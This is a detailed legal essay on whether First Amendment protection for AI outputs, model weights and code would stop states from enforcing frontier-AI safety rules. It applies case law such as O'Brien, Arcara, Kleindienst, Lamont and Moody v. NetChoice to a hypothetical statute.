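# Whether constitutional speech protection for AI would block safety regulation

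## The question and the legal tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Much of what AI systems produce is words, images and computer code, so companies can challenge safety regulation, meaning law that aims to prevent serious harm from these systems, as a restriction on speech. For example, if a state ordered a company to keep its chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, the company could sue, arguing that the order abridges its own speech or its users'. A judge would then have to choose which constitutional test to apply. Governments nearly always pass the most lenient test and rarely pass the strictest, so this choice often decides the case.

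Lawyers and scholars disagree about which test courts should apply. Some, including the law professor Peter Salib in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argue that if courts treat the outputs of AI systems (the text, images, sound, code or actions they produce) as protected speech, the laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe will struggle to survive. They think courts should therefore review safety laws under the more lenient tests. Others, including free-speech organisations, argue that people increasingly learn and write through AI, so a government with power over outputs has power over what its citizens can find out. They see strong constitutional protection as the safeguard against that power, and think a safety law that cannot meet the demanding tests should be struck down.

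Both camps start from the same limit on who can violate the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, explains that the speech clause generally constrains only government action. This includes federal, state and local laws, as well as less formal acts such as a prosecution or a public institution's policy, so a state has no more freedom to restrict speech than Congress has. A private developer that trains its own model to refuse questions about nerve agents raises no constitutional question. However, the First Amendment forbids officials from coercing a private company into suppressing somebody else's speech.

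### An example statute

Safety rules differ a good deal in how close they come to speech, and an invented law makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose that a state enacts a statute for developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, with five duties. A developer must:

1. register training runs above 10^26 operations with a state office;
2. test each model for biological and cyber-attack capability and obtain the office's approval before release;
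3. prevent outputs that materially help mass-casualty attacks;
4. publish a safety plan;
5. pay damages for harm caused by unreasonable design.

A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The 10^26 threshold is a number of arithmetic steps in that computation, so it is the same for a model trained on poetry as for one trained on genomes. Checking whether an output violates the duty to prevent certain outputs, however, requires looking at what the output contains.

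A developer could raise a different speech objection to each of the five rules. It might argue that registration forces it to report to the state, that the approval duty makes it ask permission before publishing, and that the output duty bans a subject. It might also argue that the safety plan makes it speak when it would rather stay silent, and that an award of damages punishes it for words its model produced.

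### From the claim of speech to the choice of test

A court that hears these objections first asks whether speech is involved at all. If it is, the court asks whether the law aims at the speech or regulates something else and burdens speech incidentally. The answer determines which test the law must pass. Lawyers spend much of a free-speech case on the questions that determine the test because, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, there is no one-size-fits-all test.

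Courts interpret "speech" broadly. It includes written and spoken words, photographs, films and video games, as well as making and distributing them. It also includes an editor's selection and arrangement of other people's work. Conduct counts as speech when it communicates, such as burning a flag at a political protest. A court is more likely to find that conduct communicates if the person meant to convey a particular message and onlookers would probably understand it.

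In the example statute, only the safety plan is fairly clearly speech, since a company writes it for the public. For the rest, the parties would first have to identify the speech at issue. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, report two arguments from critics of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. The critics argued that weights resemble computer code, which some courts have treated as speech, and that outputs are speech in their own right. The three law professors reject both arguments as too broad. Even if a court agreed with them about weights, a law that restricted the release of weights might still burden people who use the model to write, and the court would then consider how the law affects those people.

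If a law regulates conduct that expresses nothing, the First Amendment may not apply. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that it did not apply when officials enforced a general public-health law against premises that happened to house a bookshop. Government may also usually punish some categories of speech, such as defamation and fraud, but a law can still fail if it singles out some of that speech for the ideas it conveys. In 1992 the Court struck down a St. Paul ordinance against "fighting words", an unprotected category, because it covered only those that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion.

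If protected speech is involved, courts next ask whether the law is content based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject, message or viewpoint. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* compares a content-based sign law with one that was neutral on its face. Officials enforcing the first had to read a sign to know which rule applied, while the second classified signs by location. A law with neutral wording can still be content based in its design or purpose.

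A law burdens speech incidentally when it regulates something other than expression but restricts speech as a side effect. Salib and colleagues give the example of a dry state that bans outdoor fires. Protesters temporarily cannot burn effigies, but the ban is meant to prevent wildfires. A legislature cannot make a burden incidental simply by wording a statute as a regulation of conduct. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that a ban on material support for terrorist groups might be described as directed at conduct. But it scrutinized the law more closely because these plaintiffs came under it by seeking to communicate a message.

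### The tests

Strict scrutiny is the usual test for content-based laws. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, which here means that it serves that interest by the least restrictive means. The Supreme Court has accepted national security and the physical and psychological well-being of minors as compelling interests, at least in some settings, and governments that lose tend to lose on tailoring. They can also lose for lack of evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, said that the state had to identify an actual problem in need of solving, and struck the ban down.

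Intermediate scrutiny applies to most laws that burden speech without regard to its content. One version covers the time, place or manner of speech, such as a city's control over concert volume in a park, and requires that the law leave speakers ample other ways to reach their audience. A related version covers restrictions on commercial speech, chiefly advertising. The version that matters most for AI comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968).

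On 31 March 1966, David O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration cards in front of a crowd on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. O'Brien said he did it to persuade others to adopt his antiwar beliefs. He was convicted under a 1965 law that made it a crime to knowingly destroy or mutilate a draft card. An appeals court then held the law unconstitutional. Another rule already required registrants to carry their cards, so the court concluded that Congress must have been targeting people who burned them in public.

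The Supreme Court disagreed and reinstated the sentence. It assumed for the sake of argument that the burning communicated something, and then held that when one act combines speech and nonspeech elements, a sufficiently important interest in regulating the nonspeech element can justify incidental limits on speech. A law of this kind is valid if it meets four conditions:

- the government has the constitutional power to enact it;
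- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression;
- the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

Congress has broad power to raise armies, which met the first condition. Draft cards proved that a man had registered, made it easier for him and his local board to communicate, and reminded him to report a change of address. The government therefore had a substantial interest in keeping them intact, whatever anyone meant by burning them. The law covered cards destroyed in private as well as those burned before a crowd. The Supreme Court found that the law also met the last condition because it was narrow and precisely drawn.

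O'Brien also argued that Congress had really wanted to silence protesters. The Supreme Court answered that it would not strike down an otherwise constitutional statute because of a bad motive. A legislature's purpose still matters, though, because the third condition depends on the interest the government asserts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Texas defended a law that restricted how large social-media platforms remove or demote their users' posts. The state openly said that it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. The Court replied that this interest was related to the suppression of expression, so the law, as applied to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube, was unlikely to pass even intermediate scrutiny. A state that regulates AI to prevent attacks is more likely to meet this condition than one that regulates it to make chatbots politically balanced.

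Courts now apply the fourth condition less strictly than its wording suggests. A law under intermediate scrutiny need not be the least restrictive means of achieving the government's goal, but it fails if a substantial part of its burden on speech does not advance that goal. This looser requirement is the main practical difference from strict scrutiny, and Salib and colleagues relied on it when they argued that SB 1047 would pass the test.

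Rational basis review is the most lenient test. A law passes if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, and the challenger has to show that it is not. Courts use this test for ordinary regulation of business and conduct. In a comparable case, *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld heavier sentences for crimes motivated by bias. It treated the law as a rule about conduct and found that the state had an adequate explanation for it beyond disagreement with the offenders' beliefs.

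A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires official permission for it. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Bernstein, who had developed an encryption algorithm as an academic project, argued that he could not publish or teach it without the government's permission, and a federal district court agreed that the scheme violated his rights. The litigation left no precedent that binds courts today. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish such licensing procedures from what they call classic prior restraints, such as an order that classifies research and so bars its publication. Courts presume that a classic restraint is unconstitutional, and the government can overcome that presumption only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the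 licensing of AI models more leniently if the procedure includes safeguards for the applicant. The approval duty in the example statute would test that expectation.

Compelled speech is a legal duty to say or publish something. Florida once required any newspaper that attacked a political candidate's record to print the candidate's reply. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck the law down because it replaced the editor's judgment about what to print with the state's.

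Courts review some compelled statements, such as product warnings, less strictly. Under the *Zauderer* standard, named after a 1985 decision, government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own goods or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing consumer deception (some courts accept other purposes) and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. A Congressional Research Service paper on categories of speech (2024) places this standard between rational basis review and intermediate scrutiny.

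Judges can apply *Zauderer* to similar facts and disagree. Texas and Florida both required platforms to explain to users why they had removed a post. The federal appeals court for Florida thought this unduly burdensome because a platform makes millions of such decisions a day. The appeals court for Texas disagreed because the platforms already ran a complaints process and needed only to expand it. The duty to publish a safety plan would raise the same question about burden, as well as the prior question of whether a developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk is "purely factual and uncontroversial."

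### How a court blocks a law

A developer that objects to a statute can wait until the state enforces it and then plead the First Amendment as a defence. More often, a company or its trade association sues first, arguing that the threat of penalties already deters protected speech. Such a suit can take years, so the challenger usually asks at the outset for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the law while the lawsuit proceeds. The judge predicts who will win and weighs the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. An injunction can therefore suspend a safety law for years before any final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

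Texas and Florida both enacted laws regulating social media platforms in 2021. Two trade associations sued, and federal district courts in both states suspended the laws within the year. One appeals court upheld the injunction before it, and the other reversed. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both appellate rulings and sent the cases back for further review. Three years after enactment, no court had finally decided whether either law was valid.

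The Court sent the cases back because the associations had brought facial challenges, which attack a law itself. An as-applied challenge claims that a law is unconstitutional when the state enforces it against particular conduct of the challenger. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a short guide to the decision, notes that the two differ mainly in the breadth of the remedy. If a developer wins an as-applied case, the state may not enforce the law against that developer's activity but may still enforce it in other situations. If a court holds a provision invalid on its face, the state may not enforce it against anyone.

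Outside free-speech law, someone challenging a law on its face generally has to show that it has no valid applications. In First Amendment cases, the challenger only has to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate ones. Courts use this lower standard because they worry that a sweeping law will frighten people into silence. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court held that judges must first work out everything the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and then compare those with the rest. The lower courts had looked almost only at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had established whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filters or customer reviews on Etsy, and the answer might differ for each.

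That requirement helps a state defend a broad safety law against a challenge to the whole law. The same frontier model may write a novel, answer a chemist's question and design a protein, so a judge hearing a facial challenge to the output duty would have to find out how much of what the duty forbids is expression and how much is closer to the operation of a machine. A developer could avoid most of that inquiry by suing over a single application of the law, such as a penalty for a chatbot's summary of a published virology paper. Other developers could still bring such suits if a facial challenge failed.

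Courts can also strike one provision and leave the rest of a law in force if the rest can operate without it. In 2020 the Supreme Court did this with a federal statute on robocalls, removing an exception that favoured one kind of call and keeping the general ban. A challenge to the example statute would probably also proceed duty by duty. A developer that won an injunction against the output duty would still have to register its training runs. The speech argument about damages might not come up until an injured person sued and the developer raised it in its defence.

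## Rules on what AI systems may output

Duty 3 of the example statute requires developers to prevent outputs that materially help mass-casualty attacks. Suppose a state fines a company because its chatbot gave a tester a workable method for making a nerve agent, and the company sues. The judge's choice of test will depend on how she classifies the chatbot's answer. If she treats it as protected speech, the state must satisfy strict scrutiny or something at least as demanding. If she treats it as a tool that people use to speak, the state faces intermediate scrutiny. If she treats it as something people want to hear from a source with no rights of its own, the state may need only a legitimate reason. Salib argues that outputs are nobody's protected speech, so strict scrutiny would not apply.

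### Why regulators would examine outputs

A language model's weights are numbers that an automatic process adjusts during training until the model reproduces patterns in a vast body of text. Nobody writes them the way the programmers of the video game Pong wrote rules for the size of the court and the speed of the ball. Even an old model such as GPT-3 has more than a hundred billion weights. Researchers can look at any of them, but they cannot work out from them how the model will answer a new question.

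Salib infers that a legislature cannot simply require safe weights, because nobody could say which weights would be safe. Rules about training data have a similar problem, since no choice of data guarantees what a model will learn. But once a model can answer questions, a regulator can ask it dangerous ones and attach legal consequences to its answers. If the model often gave highly dangerous answers, the law might forbid its release or even require the developer to destroy it. If it gave only mildly dangerous answers, and rarely, the law might charge the developer for each one.

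Developers have some control over what their models produce. In one common method, people rate a model's answers for qualities such as helpfulness and danger, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour answers like the ones rated best. This makes dangerous answers rarer, but the model usually keeps the ability to give them, and users have repeatedly found prompts that get round the training. Even if a law required developers to carry out safety training, somebody would still have to read the model's outputs to find out whether it had worked.

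Other safety rules do not regulate outputs. The example statute's registration duty is one, and a state could also forbid operators of critical systems from connecting them to the internet. Salib accepts that such measures help with particular risks, but he regards them as second best. Taking a power station off the internet makes it harder to hack but does not protect people from an engineered virus. He claims that an effective set of safety laws will need some rules about outputs, and the rest of his argument concerns those rules.

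### The tests for protected speech

Salib thinks that if AI outputs were protected speech, courts would call a rule on outputs content based, because an official would have to read an output to know whether the rule applied. Instructions for making a toxin, for example, may look much like instructions for making bubble bath. A content-based rule would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Salib thinks a rule confined to the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for the nerve agent VX, might pass, but he doubts that a rule with a margin of safety around those outputs would.

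The state might instead ask for a more specialised test, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which government may punish speech that encourages lawbreaking if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. The intent requirement is hard to apply to a machine. Courts have no settled way to determine what a model intended, and the developer usually meant to prevent such output, having trained the model to refuse.

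Imminence is no easier to show. Duty 3 is meant to catch a dangerous answer during testing, perhaps months before any member of the public could use the model. Even after release, a person who obtained a method for growing a virus would have to find materials and do the laboratory work. *Brandenburg* also may not apply at all, since a list of reagents and temperatures does not urge anyone to do anything. If a judge decided that it did not apply, the state would again have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

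Some scholars expect less difficulty in regulating outputs that fall into categories of speech courts value less, such as defamation or threats. Salib replies that these categories have their own state-of-mind rules. A public official who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice" under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals must prove at least negligence under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for a threat must show that the speaker was reckless about its threatening nature.

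A court could look for the required state of mind in the developer, since it cannot find one in the model. Negligence would be the easiest standard to apply, because it depends on what a careful developer would have done, though Salib expects even negligence to be hard to prove in such a technical and fast-moving field. Recklessness would be easier to show if the company's own tests had produced the nerve-agent method and it had released the model anyway. But the state would probably fail if nobody had foreseen the answer, and duty 3 is meant in large part to address unforeseen answers.

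### Whose speech an output might be

Several theories would give outputs full protection. One treats them as the speech of the company that created the model, because it chose the training data and shaped the answers. Another treats them as the speech of the user, who employs the model as an instrument. A third, the listener theory, relies on people's right to receive information, regardless of who is speaking. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, combines the listener theory with a right of editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a majority of the Supreme Court explained that a social-media platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts. Barthold argues that a developer does the same when it selects training data and limits what its model will say. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett was unsure that the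 majority's reasoning extends to AI. She asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful and should be removed.

Salib rejects the creator theory because developers are not trying to say anything in particular through their models. The designer of a video game about life under a totalitarian government works to keep the game on that theme, whereas a company that builds a language model wants it to discuss everything. GPT-4 could describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, but probably no one at OpenAI had a message to convey about it.

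Salib argues that training a model to have certain values does not make its answers the developer's speech. He compares training to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the girl says she loves her aunt, the mother may still dislike the aunt, and nobody would take the girl's words as a statement of the mother's feelings.

Salib treats users similarly. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain, the mistake is Betty's. Amber becomes a speaker only if she adopts the poem, for example by reciting it in the street. An output rule applies earlier, when the model produces the text. It could forbid releasing a model that designs chemical weapons without forbidding a company to publish a formula it had already obtained. Salib would also exempt output that merely repeats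 what the user typed, since the user already has that information.

The remaining possible speakers are the AI system itself and the company as a corporation. Salib sees no basis in current law for giving First Amendment rights to software, since foreigners outside the United States have none and a federal appeals court once said the same of a talking cat. Corporations do have speech rights, but as he reads the cases, those rights come from the people behind the corporation. He argues that if no person can claim an output as speech, the company cannot either.

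Volokh, Lemley and Henderson considered the creator theory in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) and found it difficult. They compare a developer to a publisher who founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting, since both influence the words without writing them. But they concede that models produce text no employee has seen or predicted, and that judges would struggle to draw a line based on how much humans were involved. They leave the question open because they think users' rights make it unnecessary to answer.

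Barthold defends the developer's claim more firmly. He relies on *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a parade who admitted almost everyone and imposed no single theme. He also mentions Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where his paint would land. He argues that speech protection requires only that people made choices at some point in the process and that the finished product is expressive.

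He acknowledges that the passage on editorial control in *Moody* was not strictly necessary to the ruling, although the majority wrote it to guide the lower courts. He also complains that judges have treated questions Barrett raised as if she had answered them. In 2025 a federal district court in Florida drew on her opinion when it declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. The parties later settled, so the court never made a final ruling on the question.

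Editorial control is an awkward basis for attacking duty 3. Barthold argues that companies exercise editorial judgement when they try to stop their models from helping people hack computers or build illegal weapons. If a user tricks such a model into giving a nerve-agent method, the company had already decided to exclude that answer. A fine might push the company to make its model refuse more requests than the company would like, which is a real burden, but the state would not be overruling a decision to include the method. A developer that deliberately built a model to answer every question would have a better claim.

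Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks the search for a human speaker is a distraction. He notes that courts protect corporate speech, anonymous speech, and video games whose characters respond to the player. Courts have also treated recipes and instruction manuals as speech, which matters for duty 3 because it makes it harder for a state to argue that a laboratory method is too practical to count as speech.

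His other examples give his argument less support. An anonymous pamphlet has an author, even if nobody knows who it is, and a video game has designers who meant to tell a story. These cases show that a court need not identify the speaker, but they do not settle what happens when there may be no speaker at all. He has to rely on the listener theory for that.

### Listening to a source without rights

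Salib agrees that people have a constitutional interest in hearing what AI systems produce, but he thinks the interest is weak when the source has no rights. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford, and the government kept him out under a law that denied visas to advocates of world communism. The Supreme Court held that Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter the country. It accepted that the academics had an interest in hearing him, but it upheld his exclusion because the government had a legitimate and genuine reason. The Court did not apply strict scrutiny, even though the law singled out a political doctrine.

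If courts treated an AI system like the Belgian, duty 3 would pass easily. Preventing chemical and biological attacks is plainly a legitimate purpose, and a state can describe the forbidden outputs without mentioning politics. The obvious reply is that *Kleindienst* was an immigration case, and the law professor Cass Sunstein has argued that it has little to say outside that setting. Salib answers with two other decisions:

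- *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) also concerned a foreigner who published communist literature, but he was already living in the United States and therefore had speech rights. The Supreme Court held that the government could not deport him without proving that he advocated the violent overthrow of the government.
- *Pell v. Procunier* (1974) had nothing to do with immigration. California prison officials could refuse to let journalists interview particular prisoners face to face, because the publicity had given some inmates a disruptive influence over others. The Court held that the prisoners had no right to such interviews and upheld the rule against the journalists too.

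The comparison with *Bridges* shows that it matters a great deal whether the speaker has rights, but not that listeners have weak rights in ordinary life. Judges tend to defer to officials at the border and in prisons, and a person asking a chatbot a question at home is in neither setting. *Kleindienst* also concerned a visit, whereas duty 3 would stop the words themselves from reaching the reader.

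The main authority on the other side is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted an issue of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*. Federal law let the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down as a limit on the addressee's First Amendment rights. Lyons, Barthold, and Volokh and colleagues all cite the case to show that Americans may receive speech whether or not its source has rights.

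Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about privacy and compelled speech, because the card forced people to identify themselves to the government as readers of communist material. He describes the harm fairly, and duty 3 would not make anyone register. But the Court said the right at stake was the addressee's. In a separate opinion that Volokh and colleagues cite, Justice William Brennan thought it unclear whether the First Amendment protected foreign propaganda as such, and relied on the recipients' right to receive it. Duty 3 would also be more restrictive in one respect, since Lamont could have received his magazine by returning the card.

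A second prison case, *Procunier v. Martinez* (1974), weakens Salib's argument more than he acknowledges. In it, the Supreme Court ruled against the censorship of prisoners' letters. Salib distinguishes it from *Pell* because prisoners keep a right to send letters, so the case involved a protected speaker. But Volokh and colleagues quote the Court's description of *Martinez* two years later, in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council*. The Court said it had not needed to assess the prisoners' rights, because censoring the letters equally infringed the rights of the intended recipients outside. On that account, listeners' own rights were enough to defeat the censorship, even in a prison.

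Salib's test may not protect AI output on political subjects, a problem he does not fully address. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law that restricts AI output criticising the government or discussing abortion. Most people would expect such a law to fail, but *Kleindienst* upheld a law aimed at a political doctrine. Salib would require the government's reason to be legitimate and not a pretext, so a judge could still strike the law down if she recognised that the safety rationale was false, but people who fear state control of information will not want to depend on judges to do this.

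Barthold thinks *Smith v. California* (1959) rules out limiting the listener's right to whatever AI companies lawfully supply. Los Angeles had made booksellers liable for obscene books on their shelves even if they did not know what the books contained. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because a cautious bookseller would stock only what he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. A developer that had to pay for every forbidden answer might similarly make its model refuse ordinary questions about chemistry.

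None of these decisions concerned detailed instructions for killing large numbers of people. They suggest that listeners can win a free speech case even if the speaker has no constitutional protection, but a judge could accept that and still uphold a narrow rule on AI output, whichever test she applied.

### Outputs as tools for speaking

Salib's other proposal for lenient review is to treat outputs as tools. People use models to correct their grammar or suggest an outline, much as they use a loudspeaker to reach a crowd. Courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny to regulation of such tools. This approach is difficult to apply to duty 3, which distinguishes between outputs by their content.

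Salib answers with *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). Renton had restricted adult cinemas to certain parts of the city, and officials had to know what kind of films a cinema showed to apply the rule. The Supreme Court still applied the more lenient test, because the city was trying to prevent crime and could justify the rule without objecting to what the films expressed. He argues that duty 3 is similar. An official has to read an output to learn whether it contains a plan for attacking a power station, but the purpose of the rule is to prevent the attack.

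Volokh and colleagues also call AI a tool for speech, but think it deserves as much protection as a camera. Several appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public, because the recording makes later speech possible, and the Supreme Court has protected film and the internet. Salib considered this argument and rejected it, favouring intermediate scrutiny.

Even if something is a tool, the legal test for restricting it depends on what the restriction targets. A city that bans loudspeakers after ten at night is regulating noise, but a city that bans them only when they carry speeches against a war is regulating the speeches. The tool theory therefore depends on which of these bans duty 3 resembles, and the comparison with *Renton* is weakest on this point. The city in *Renton* was worried about crime around the cinemas, which did not depend on what audiences learned from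 the films. Duty 3 aims to prevent harm that occurs because somebody reads an answer, understands it and follows it.

A judge who accepted this objection could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, where the law also applied to the plaintiffs because they were communicating. She could add that Renton's cinemas could show the same films in another part of the city, while duty 3 would forbid the model from giving the method to anyone. Salib's partial answer to this last point is that a rule about one medium usually leaves others open, and duty 3 would not stop a chemist from writing the method in a book.

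The objection is much weaker when nobody reads the output. If a model acting on its own shuts down a power station by sending commands to its control system, the harm does not depend on anyone learning anything. The state could therefore defend a penalty as a rule about conduct, whether or not *Renton* applies. Duty 3 covers both these commands and written answers, and a court might well apply different tests to each.

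For written answers, the disagreement is mainly about how much protection listeners' interest in receiving AI outputs deserves when there is no protected speaker. Volokh and colleagues agree with Salib that AI programs have no constitutional rights, and they do not insist that the developer is speaking. Salib accepts that outputs closely resemble speech and that people have an interest in receiving them. A judge who followed *Lamont* could treat the answer about a nerve agent as protected without deciding whose speech it was, and the state would probably have to defend duty 3 under strict scrutiny. If she followed *Kleindienst*, a genuine safety reason would be enough, unless the developer could show that the answer was its own speech.

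## Rules on training, computing power and release treated as conduct

Duty 3 is vulnerable to a free speech challenge because an official has to read an output to know whether a developer has broken the rule. A legislature can avoid this by regulating what developers do, such as running computers, storing files and giving them to others. If a court agrees that such a rule regulates conduct, the state will face intermediate scrutiny at most, and often only rational basis review.

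Duty 1, which requires developers to register large training runs, is a rule of this kind. Suppose the legislature adds three more rules. A developer must protect its model weights from theft. It may not publish the weights of a model that could materially help a mass-casualty attack. It may not let its AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, enter other people's computers without permission.

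### Registering training runs

The main authority for this approach is a case that began in the autumn of 1982, when a deputy sheriff went undercover at the Village Books and News Store in Kenmore, New York, which sold sexually explicit books and had booths for watching films. He saw customers engaging in sexual acts, and on at least four occasions men offered him sex for money. The county sued under a public-health law that allowed a court to close a building for a year if it was used for prostitution. New York's highest court ruled for the shop. It applied the *O'Brien* test and reasoned that a judge could forbid the sexual activity without stopping the sale of books.

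The Supreme Court, in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc* (1986), reversed that decision. Burning a draft card had at least some claim to be expression, but the sexual activity in the shop had none, so *O'Brien* did not apply. The Court added that nearly every penalty leaves somebody less able to speak. A person who has to pay damages has less money for political advertising, for example, but nobody thinks this gives him a First Amendment defence. The Court said it had examined such penalties under the First Amendment in only two situations:

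- the conduct that led to the penalty had a significant expressive element;
- the law regulated something nonexpressive but inevitably singled out people engaged in expression.

Three justices dissented, pointing out that the Court had previously struck down general laws that unduly penalised speech. The majority replied that the conduct in those cases, such as a noisy demonstration, was closely connected to expression.

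Duty 1 regulates a computation. The state office needs to know how many operations a training run will use, which it can learn without reading the model's output. Mark and Scher place the hardware outside the First Amendment, and running a data centre does not communicate a message. The first situation in *Arcara* therefore does not arise, and a court would probably apply rational basis review to the threshold itself.

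The registration form raises a separate issue because it requires the company to give the state information. A form that covers only the date, place and size of the training run resembles the factual reports that many businesses file with regulators. The developer would have a much stronger compelled-speech claim if the state also asked how the model will discuss abortion.

The second situation in *Arcara* is a greater threat to duty 1. It comes from *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which concerned a tax on the paper and ink used in publications. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of these supplies each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. Although the tax did not depend on what a newspaper printed, and ink by itself expresses nothing, the Supreme Court struck the tax down because the burden fell almost entirely on the press.

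A developer could argue that computing power is to AI what ink is to newspapers. The threshold of 10^26 operations works much like the exemption in Minnesota's ink tax, since it spares small developers and reaches a few large ones whose products mostly generate text and speech. The state could reply that the threshold also covers a model that designs proteins. But if every company above the threshold makes a chatbot, this reply will not help much, because the Court in *Arcara* was concerned with a law's inevitable effect as well as its wording.

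The state's better answer is that it has a reason to treat these companies differently. Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally. A state that wants to know who is building the most capable models has to ask the companies building them. Filing a form is also a small burden for a large developer. The Court accepted in *Minneapolis Star* that newspapers must obey general economic regulation, including antitrust and wage laws. Duty 1 would probably be upheld under that case, though a tax on each operation used to train a chatbot might not be.

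### Protecting weights from theft

The security provision regulates how a developer stores its model's weights and who can access them. It might require the developer to encrypt the weights, limit how many employees can copy them and watch for intruders. None of these measures depends on what the model says, and preventing theft doesn't keep a company from communicating anything it wants to. The state would therefore probably need only a legitimate purpose. Developers could again cite *Minneapolis Star* because the provision applies only to them, but the state could answer that losing their weights would be unusually dangerous.

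A provision raises speech questions if it stops a developer from sharing information with people it chooses. A rule against showing a model's weights to an outside researcher would raise the same questions as a limit on publication, and a rule against engineers describing their training methods would restrict ordinary speech.

### Publishing weights

Some developers release their models' weights so that anyone can download, study and modify the models. A limit on releasing weights stops a transfer that both the developer and the recipient want. To defend it, the state would have to argue either that weights express nothing or that it is regulating their function and burdening expression only incidentally.

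Courts developed the second argument in cases about computer code. Film studios encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying, and a program called DeCSS removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program online, and the studios sued him under a federal law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that the code was speech because programmers could read and learn from it. But the code also unlocked DVDs when run, and the court held that the law targeted this function. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order against Corley.

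Salib and colleagues think the state could defend restrictions on model weights more easily than restrictions on DeCSS, because nobody writes weights or can read them directly. When the professors wrote in 2024, leading specialists had recently needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. The professors think raw weights carry no particular message that anyone intended or would probably understand. They conclude that SB 1047 restricted the release of weights because of what the weights enabled people to do.

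They also emphasise that the restriction was limited. A developer that could reasonably rule out certain extremely hazardous capabilities could publish its weights. Otherwise it had to take precautions against dangerous use, which it probably could not do once other people had their own copies.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write them in readable programming languages, discuss them with each other and teach them in graduate courses. Weights, however, are instructions to a machine. In the *Bernstein* encryption case, a federal appeals court declined to treat object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as speech, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat weights similarly. A legislature that followed this distinction would limit the release of weights but let developers publish their training code.

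The state would need to show more than that people cannot read the raw numbers in a model's weights. A digital recording of a protest song is also a file of numbers that nobody can read, and a ban on sharing it would plainly restrict speech. The state would have to explain why weights are different. Its best answer is that the recording contains a song somebody wrote, whereas the weights contain no particular message and can produce text on almost any subject. The developer could reply that people download the weights largely to produce text. Mark and Scher acknowledge a version of this objection, that a language model's function is itself expressive.

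A recent dispute over printable guns shows how a court might handle the problem. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. A company that distributes such files challenged the law in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New Jersey, accepted that the First Amendment covers some code but held that it does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. It affirmed the dismissal of the case because the company had not given enough facts about its files to show whether they were covered. The company had earlier declined a chance to add them.

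The state won, but Bloomberg Law, in *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), read the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection for code that judges consider expressive. To seek that protection, a developer that published model weights could describe in its complaint the researchers who study the weights and the people who write with the model. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered automatically or only when there are further signs of expression.

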